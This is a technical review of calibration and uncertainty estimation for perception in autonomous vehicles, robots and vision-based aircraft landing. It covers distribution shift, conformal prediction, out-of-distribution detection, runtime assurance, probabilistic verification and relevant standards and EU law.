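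Hekler and colleagues, who found recent ImageNet classifiers underconfident on familiar photographs, also tested them on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Such a shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. In the older networks, this worsened the existing overconfidence. In the recent ones, it cancelled some of the underconfidence, so their expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence beforehand, leaving none to offset the effect of the shift. At the two strongest levels of corruption, the ECE of one recent network, EVA, was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

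A team building a driving system can't count on recent networks to stay calibrated when images are corrupted. After Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with corruption. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on vast numbers of similar images rather than to the networks' design.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a new region. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, calibration under shift improved most when unrelated images (photographs of textures) were added, equal to about 10% of the calibration set. This often worsened calibration in familiar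 conditions, perhaps because it lowers confidence everywhere. Ensembles were even better calibrated, provided that each network was calibrated without the textures before the predictions were averaged.

However, when Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite images, neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could offset the damage from simulated clouds and other corruptions. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet confidence stayed so high that a rule that abstains at low confidence would have accepted nearly every answer. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) likewise finds that, for street scenes, ensembling alone does not reliably correct miscalibration on corrupted images.

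### Driving detectors at night

The detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear days show why a low ECE can mislead. The table gives the ECE over all detections and the share of people each detector found.

| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | People found, clear day | People found, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
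| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

YOLO11m was slightly better calibrated at night, but it missed almost two thirds of the people. Missed people have no box, so they do not affect the ECE. The night images come from a different dataset, so darkness may not explain the whole difference.

Confidence thresholds also become unreliable when conditions change. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss 20% of objects on clear days. At night it missed 28 to 36%. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the miss rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Using separate thresholds also requires the car to detect the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

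Taylor and colleagues then trained a second model to estimate the probability that each detected box is real. On new frames from the dataset used for fitting, its ECE was 0.11 percentage points. In foggy frames from another dataset, 17% of the detections that the model gave a probability near 9% were real. A rule that discards everything below 9% would therefore discard too many real objects in fog.

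### A robot trained in simulation

Argüello Ron and colleagues measured what happens when a search-and-rescue robot moves from simulation to the real world. They used 1,240 images of a disaster arena: 505 simulated images and 735 photographs of a physical build of the same arena. A terrain classifier labels small patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. A segmenter labels individual pixels and leaves a pixel blank if its confidence is too low. They fitted the corrections in the table on simulated images only.

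| | Classifier, simulated | Classifier, real | Segmenter, simulated | Segmenter, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.581 | 0.540 | 0.985 |
| ECE, uncorrected | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| ECE, temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| ECE, Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| ECE, isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |

The classifier's ECE rose by 0.018 from simulated to real images, but this rise could be due to chance. The 11,413 real test patches come from only 72 photographs, and patches from the same photograph resemble each other. When Argüello Ron and colleagues treated each photograph as a cluster, the 95% interval for the rise ran from −0.022 to 0.059. Treating the patches as independent would give an interval from 0.005 to 0.032 and make the rise statistically significant. The larger problem is that the classifier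 was already overconfident in simulation, where its average confidence was about 0.99 but it was right 60% of the time.

The segmenter's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035, but its emission coverage, the share of pixels that receive any label, also fell, from 6.0% to 1.0%. It labelled only the easiest pixels, and 98.5% of the scored labels were correct. The scoring also excluded pixels whose true class was not grass, gravel or wood, so the ECE of 0.035 is based on only 217,528 pixels, about 0.3% of those in the real test images.

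The corrections had opposite effects on the two models. Isotonic regression lowered the classifier's ECE on real images by 82%, and temperature scaling did about as well. For the segmenter, temperature scaling raised the ECE 18-fold. The segmenter had been overconfident in simulation, so the fit produced a temperature of 19. On real images, this lowered its average confidence to roughly 0.34, although it labelled nearly all the pixels correctly. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also raised its ECE about sevenfold, so switching methods would not have solved the problem. Testing the corrections on a small labelled set of real images would have revealed it.

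### "No obstacle reported" and "free space confirmed"

A rule such as "stop if an obstacle is detected" does nothing when the segmenter returns no label. Since a missing fact usually counts as false, these two rules for a region of the scene behave very differently:

```
continue :- not obstacle.
continue :- free_space.
```

The first rule lets the robot enter any region the segmenter left blank, which is 99% of the pixels in real images. The second rule requires positive evidence that a region is free, such as a terrain label or a depth measurement that shows flat ground. A region with neither a detected obstacle nor confirmed free space is unknown, and the robot can slow down, look again or call an operator.

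Under the cautious rule, a robot with this segmenter would hardly move, but its stopping reveals a fault that would go unnoticed under the first rule. Emission coverage can also serve as an alarm, since the robot can measure it during operation without true labels. A drop from 6% to 1% in an arena with the same layout is a clear warning, although in general a low value can also mean that the scene contains nothing the segmenter was trained to recognize.

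Lowering the confidence threshold does not recover all missed objects. Taylor and colleagues kept every detection with a score above 0.001, and their detector still missed 11 to 18% of objects.

### Weighted and adaptive conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction relaxes the exchangeability assumption to allow for changes in appearance. It weights each calibration image by how common such images are in the new conditions relative to the calibration set. If 10% of the calibration images show night but half of the new ones do, each night image gets a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 0.56. The method then uses the weighted scores to set the cutoff for the prediction sets. Weighting can't help if the calibration set has no night images.

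Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects itself during operation. After each prediction it checks whether the set contained the true label and changes the permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$ for the next one. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, give the update, which without delay is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

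Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

Argüello Ron and colleagues tried these methods on the terrain classifier, calibrating on simulated images. The table shows coverage on real images and the average number of labels per set, out of five possible labels.

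| Method | Target 95% | Target 90% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100%, 5.00 | 100%, 5.00 | 100%, 5.00 |
| Weighted | 100%, 5.00 | 100%, 5.00 | 100%, 5.00 |
| Ordinary, after temperature scaling | 100%, 5.00 | 93.0%, 4.03 | 79.4%, 2.53 |
| Adaptive | 95.7%, 4.22 | 90.7%, 3.52 | 80.6%, 2.53 |

The ordinary and weighted methods always returned all five labels. They scored each calibration image by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. The classifier gives nearly all its probability to one label, so this sum is close to 1 whether that label is right or wrong. The cutoff then also becomes 1, and every label qualifies. Weighting doesn't help because it only changes how much each score counts, and the scores are almost all equal.

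The adaptive method came within one percentage point of every target, but its update rule nearly guarantees this result. If $\alpha_t$ reaches 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, and if $\alpha_t$ reaches 1, the set is empty and always misses. So $\alpha_t$ stays between about 0 and 1, which keeps the miss rate over the 10,413 patches tested within about one point of the target.

The sets should therefore be judged by their size, and by that measure the gain is small. One of the five labels, "background", was never correct in this test. A system that returned only the top label for a random 22% of the patches and all four terrain labels for the rest would also have a coverage of about 90.7%, with an average of 3.3 labels per patch instead of 3.5.

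### True labels during operation

The adaptive method got its true labels from annotated test photographs, which a robot in a collapsed building does not have. The robot may learn what the terrain was by walking on it, and a car may read a traffic sign correctly once it is close. But such labels arrive late and only for some objects.

El Halabi and Brandt study the delay for forecasts, where the truth always arrives eventually. In their method, a label that arrives $\tau$ steps late updates the prediction made when it arrives, which creates $\tau$ separate sequences, each updated once every $\tau$ steps. Suppose a car drives into fog and every set starts to miss the true label. With the values above, it takes 12 updates to push $\alpha_t$ below 0, after which the sets contain every label. If labels arrive at once, this takes 0.4 seconds at 30 frames per second. If they arrive a minute late,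 it takes about 12 minutes. In their simulations, the harm from a delay depended partly on how long past errors remain informative, so a delay that is harmless in steady rain could be serious in patchy fog.

Labels that never arrive are a worse problem for driving. A missed pedestrian who steps back from the kerb "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues put it. If the system records the frame as correct, $\alpha_t$ rises and the next prediction sets shrink when they should grow.

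A team can instead collect a small labelled sample from the new conditions before the system operates there. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the sample to train an audit model that estimates how likely the old classifier is to be right on each input. It uses the rest to set the cutoff for the prediction sets, which guarantees the target coverage on average until conditions change again. Ordinary conformal prediction on the same sample would also reach that target on average, but in the paper's experiments the audit model improved coverage on the inputs where the old classifier was weak.

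### Detecting unfamiliar objects

None of these corrections helps with an armchair on the road if the only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and background. Softmax divides by a sum over the known classes, so the armchair's scores still sum to 1. At best, they give the probability of each class assuming the object belongs to one of the three. A prediction set has the same limit because it can contain only known labels. Separate sigmoids could all give low scores, but ordinary training does not optimize them to do so for objects absent from the training data.

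The rule layer therefore needs a separate signal that the object is unfamiliar. The scope check in an uncertainty wrapper can use GPS to detect a foreign country, but it cannot detect an unfamiliar object such as an armchair. One simple signal, MaxLogit, uses the largest logit before softmax. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same softmax scores as −6, −9 and −10, but the low maximum of −6 suggests that the object resembles none of the classes.

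Benchmarks often report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, or FPR95. This is the share of familiar objects that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that does no better than chance has an FPR95 of about 95%, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes for a related problem in reinforcement learning.

Even a low FPR95 can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose FPR95 is 10% and one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 objects, the detector flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,990 familiar ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one familiar object in 1,000. Some false alarms also cluster in particular places. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that MaxLogit and another earlier method wrongly flagged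 tree trunks in lidar scans of forests.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that FPR95 also cannot show whether an object detector ignored an unfamiliar object altogether, because an ignored object has no bounding box to flag. Methods that score every pixel avoid this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests one such method on road scenes with animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris.

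A prediction can be reliable even when the image is unfamiliar. To compute the weights for conformal prediction, Argüello Ron and colleagues trained a simple model to distinguish simulated from real images by six numbers describing their colours. It ranked a random real image above a random simulated one 99.9% of the time. An alarm based on this model would have flagged almost every real photograph, although the terrain classifier was only 2.3 percentage points less accurate on them.

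With so many false alarms, braking hard for every unfamiliar object would be impractical. A more useful rule also considers position. If an unfamiliar solid object is in the car's path, the car treats it as an obstacle and ignores its class scores. The car then does not brake for a flagged tree trunk beside the road, and it does not need to label the armchair correctly.

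## Evidence of safety in whole systems

To find out whether better uncertainty estimates make a car hit fewer pedestrians, engineers have to run the same vehicle with and without those estimates and count the collisions. A low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough to show this. Only a few studies come close to making this comparison, and nearly all of their vehicles were simulated.

### Predicting whether a vehicle will stay safe

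*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses recent camera images to predict the probability that a vehicle will stay safe for a given number of frames. It tests eight predictors on a simulated racing car staying on a track, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car staying in its lane. Calibrating the predictors with isotonic regression or similar methods lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in 71 of 72 comparisons. For 90-frame predictions on the physical car, the ECE ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 before calibration and from 0.03 to 0.24 after it.

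The results for missed hazards are much worse. When used to classify situations as safe or unsafe for the same car and horizon, the predictors labeled 37 to 48% of the unsafe ones safe. Recalibrating the scores adds no information about the images. A stricter threshold would catch more unsafe situations but also stop the car more often when nothing was wrong. The car never acted on the predictions, so the study does not show whether they would have prevented any lane departures.

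Adapting the network to unfamiliar images reduced missed hazards more clearly. Mao and colleagues used 500 images that differed strongly from the training data to test the component that judges whether an image shows a safe situation. They then adjusted this component, without labels, until it gave consistent and confident answers for altered copies of the same image. The share of unsafe images that it classified as safe fell from 53% to 7% for the racing car and from 18% to 9% for the physical car.

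### Letting uncertainty change the action

A robot can act on a prediction set directly if the set is a region of space to avoid. In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) simulate a robot that fits an ellipse around the depth readings from each obstacle. The readings are noisy, so part of the obstacle can lie outside the ellipse. They apply conformal prediction with 5,000 calibration examples and find that the ellipses must be 16% longer along each axis to cover the whole obstacle 95% of the time.

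A safety controller then keeps the robot outside the enlarged ellipses while changing its planned command as little as possible. If $h$ is the remaining margin to an obstacle, the controller permits only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how fast the margin may shrink. The robot can approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer.

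The robot succeeded in 96.1% of trials with the enlarged ellipses and in 90.7% without them. Dong and colleagues do not report the number of trials or how many failures were collisions. The 95% coverage applies to each obstacle separately, so with ten obstacles the union bound guarantees only 50% coverage for all ten together.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated cruise control. The car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, and two networks estimate its lane position and that distance from camera images. A Bayesian neural network then samples true states that could have produced these estimates, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. For example, if the estimated distance is 20 metres and the samples range from 14 to 23, the controller uses 14.

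The test covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car drove safely in all 54. With the networks, it drove safely only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. It guarantees safety only if the samples always include the true state, which they did in 91.2% of the test data. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to samples that did not include the true state.

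The correction's effect also depended on the steering controller. Each controller had 15 unsafe scenarios, and the correction fixed all 15 for one controller, 12 for another and 6 for the third. All three used the same perception networks, so a measure of perception alone, such as ECE, could not have predicted this difference.

Both experiments suggest that allowing for perception errors makes a vehicle safer, but they don't show that calibration was necessary. Neither includes a baseline with a simple fixed margin, such as treating every obstacle as 20% larger.

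An intermediate measure can also improve without reducing violations. In *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman check a robot's situation against 14 rules about restricted zones, speed and similar matters. On recorded images, a planner that penalised paths near restricted zones increased the minimum clearance from 4.2 to 4.8 pixels, but the violation rate stayed at 11.8%. De Gasperis and colleagues explain that they evaluated both planners on the same sets of trajectories and that small path changes don't affect the rule checks. Their rules use no uncertainty estimates.

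### Verifying a braking system with a pessimistic detector model

Test drives cover only some of the situations a car may meet. Verification instead calculates the probability of a collision from a model of the whole system, including the detector. If the detector model is too optimistic, the calculated probability of a collision will be too low. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the detector model deliberately pessimistic.

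1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin.
2. They fit a smooth curve to the detection rate and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin.
3. They combine the intervals with a model of the car and its brakes. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision for any detection rates inside the intervals.

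Suppose the confidence interval for obstacles 30 to 35 metres away is 77 to 83%, and the curve changes by 6 percentage points over those five metres. The model then allows any detection rate from 71 to 89%.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car started 50 metres from a parked car at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of 500 runs, which puts its true probability of staying safe between 30 and 38%, with 95% confidence. The pessimistic model's range contained this whole interval for every bin width they tried. An earlier method, which uses a single detection rate per bin, never gave a range that contained the true probability. When they skipped the widening step, the range was correct only for narrow bins.

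The pessimistic model can stop a team from approving a car that crashes in two thirds of runs, but it does not make the car safer. The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection rate varies within each bin. The confidence intervals also treat the 181,000 images as independent, although they come from only 500 runs. Wide bins give a range of safety probabilities so broad that a team can learn little about the car from it.

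Using different error bounds in different situations can reduce this pessimism, since a camera may estimate position well in some and badly in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates conformal error bounds that depend on the vehicle's state. For a simulated car climbing a hill, these bounds gave a much smaller set of states the car might reach than bounds that depend only on time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to divide the states into regions and also reports less pessimistic results in two case studies. Tighter bounds let a team prove safety in more situations, but each region needs its own calibration data.

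### Detecting faults during a landing

In vision-based aircraft landing, calibration directly affects a safety check. An aircraft can compute its position by finding the four corners of the runway in a camera image, because their real coordinates are known. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict each corner's position in the image together with a standard deviation.

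The four corners give eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. This leaves two degrees of freedom for a consistency check. The system finds the position and orientation that best fit all the corners, then calculates

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the difference between the predicted and fitted coordinates, and $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation. If the standard deviations are right and no corner is badly wrong, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A large $T$ indicates a fault. Satellite navigation receivers use the same kind of test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to detect faulty satellite signals.

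With correct standard deviations, a threshold of 23 gives one false alarm per 100,000 images. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident and that its standard deviations should be about 20% larger. Without that correction, $T$ is 1.44 times too large, and the false alarm rate rises to about one in 3,000. At 30 images per second, if errors are independent, this means a false alarm about every 100 seconds instead of every 56 minutes.

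Standard deviations that are too large make $T$ too small and can hide a fault. The formula therefore implies that slight underconfidence makes the test less sensitive, but the paper calls it preferable because it would keep the test more sensitive.

For the main test, Valentin and colleagues added an artificial error of 184 metres to the position of the runway's far end. The resulting values of $T$ were clearly separate from those for normal predictions on the validation images. The test used stored images and one very large fault, so it does not show how well the system detects smaller faults in flight. The check also fails if the errors in all four corners are consistent with one another. For example, if all the corners shift as they would for an aircraft farther to the left, the wrong position fits perfectly and $T$ stays small.

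Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large the position error could be even when the test finds no fault. They call this limit the protection level:

$$PL = g\lambda + k\sigma_{\text{pos}}$$

The first term covers a faulty corner that escapes detection, where $\lambda$ is the size of fault that the test could miss and $g$ converts it into a position error. The second term covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma_{\text{pos}}$ is the standard deviation of the position and $k$ is about 4.6 for the risk limit in the paper. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, which is the largest error the landing can tolerate, the aircraft has to use other instruments.

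Both terms of the protection level are proportional to the standard deviations of the corners. If a network underestimates these by half, the protection level is also half what it should be, and the system may accept an unsafe position. Bruvik and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated runway and assumed that each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of a fault. They note that practical use requires measuring this rate and checking the network's calibration.

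*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) uses calibrated corner uncertainties for a different purpose, to weight the corners when estimating the aircraft's position.

### A verified channel that can override the network

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee. For example, a detector may miss an obstacle without reporting any uncertainty. The paper instead uses runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified channel monitors the learned one and overrides it when necessary.

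Their verified channel detects obstacles from the geometry of lidar points, without a neural network. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b$$

The constants $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.1$ metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle half a metre tall at distances up to 20 metres. This limits how fast a car can safely drive. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 20 metres from about 60 km/h, ignoring any delay.

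An earlier design, Perception Simplex, makes the car stop whenever the learned channel misses an obstacle that the verified channel classifies as critical. Synergistic Simplex adds two links between the channels. The verified channel can send the missed obstacle to the planner so the car can steer around it, and can use the network's lane detection to avoid braking for obstacles in other lanes.

Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in CARLA with an obstacle in the car's lane. To simulate a missed detection, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. The car collided in all ten runs without the verified channel and in none of the ten with it, under either design. The test shows that the override works when the network fails, but it does not measure how often a real network misses obstacles, because the experiment forced the failure.

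The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues allow the lane link because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output, but the same glare could still make both fail.

Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection have both failed. The lane error alone has a 10% chance of causing a dangerous action, and the missed obstacle has a 90% chance if nothing overrides it. By the paper's formulas, the total risk is 91% with no verified channel and 10% with Perception Simplex. If the lane error also has a 50% chance of disabling the override, the risk with Perception Simplex rises to 51%. The paper calls this added risk marginal, but it is large in this example.

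There are good reasons to use both a verified channel and calibrated probabilities. The verified channel helps prevent collisions with large stationary obstacles even when the network is wrong with high confidence. It cannot recognise a red light or predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross, so rules about these still need calibrated probabilities. A car that slows down when its perception is uncertain should also need fewer emergency stops.

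### The cost of caution

A car that never moves has no collisions, so a safety result has to be weighed against any loss in driving performance. The table shows this trade-off for the simulated experiments.

| Experiment | Safety result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, enlarged obstacles | Success rose from 90.7% to 96.1% | 2% more running time |
| Miao and colleagues, riskiest state | 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios became safe | Trips took 2.8% longer than with perfect perception |
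| Bansal and colleagues, obstacle in the car's lane | Collisions fell from 10 to 0 in 10 runs | The car stopped in all 10 runs |
| Bansal and colleagues, obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex | No collisions with or without it | Completed routes fell from 10 to 1 in 10 runs |
| Bansal and colleagues, obstacle in the next lane, with the lane link | No collisions with or without it | Completed routes fell from 10 to 7 in 10 runs |

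When the obstacle was in the next lane, Perception Simplex prevented no collisions but needlessly stopped the car in nine of ten runs. The lane link reduced the number of stopped runs to three, and the completed trips took 15.1 seconds on average instead of 10.5. The simulation ended whenever the car came to a full stop, so a real car might have continued later. In a separate test of the other link, which sent the planner information about the obstacle in time to change course, the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

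The correction in the cruise-control study caused only a small delay, but it did so even in clear weather. In the nine clear-weather scenarios, the car was already safe without the correction, which still made trips 2.6% longer on average. Such delays add up because most driving takes place in ordinary conditions.

Frequent false alarms can lead engineers to weaken a safety function, as happened with the one-second braking delay in Uber's test car. Extra checks can also backfire, as Wu and Yu's robot study suggested.

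In aviation, the main drawback is lost availability. Bruvik and colleagues calculated a protection level of more than 400 metres along the direction of flight when the system used four runway corners and the aircraft was one kilometre from the runway. A landing that allowed an error of only 40 metres could not use the four-corner system at that distance. With 30 points along the runway instead, the protection level fell below 26 metres. At two kilometres, the protection level with four corners was more than 700 metres, but less than 140 metres if another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation.

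The extra runway points and the lane link both reduce caution by adding information. Lowering the predicted standard deviations without adding information would also make the landing system available more often, but it would make the protection level wrong.

### What standards and EU law require

ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*, is a road-vehicle standard covering hazards that can occur even when no component has broken, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in fog. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test known scenarios, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not set a maximum calibration error. Developers choose and justify their own acceptance criteria and decide whether to include uncertainty estimates in the evidence.

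ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, test it, and support a structured safety argument with evidence. Calibration results can be part of that evidence, but the document prescribes no calibration method or ECE limit.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as measures that can help to achieve robustness, which fits the idea of runtime assurance. Article 13 requires the systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Both articles require the instructions for use to state the accuracy that these organisations can expect, and Article 13 also requires them to state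 any known circumstances that could affect it.

Neither article mentions calibration or requires a confidence score. A declared accuracy figure does not show whether the scores are calibrated. The developer has to decide whether to provide a score, how to test it and how to explain its meaning.

Articles 13 and 15 also do not apply directly to most of the examples here. Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by EU vehicle and aviation laws from most of the Act. Instead, under Articles 102 to 109, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Under the 2024 text, Articles 13 and 15 can apply directly to other products, such as a robot with an AI safety component that needs third-party approval.

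The original application dates were 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers can check the amended text for the dates in force.
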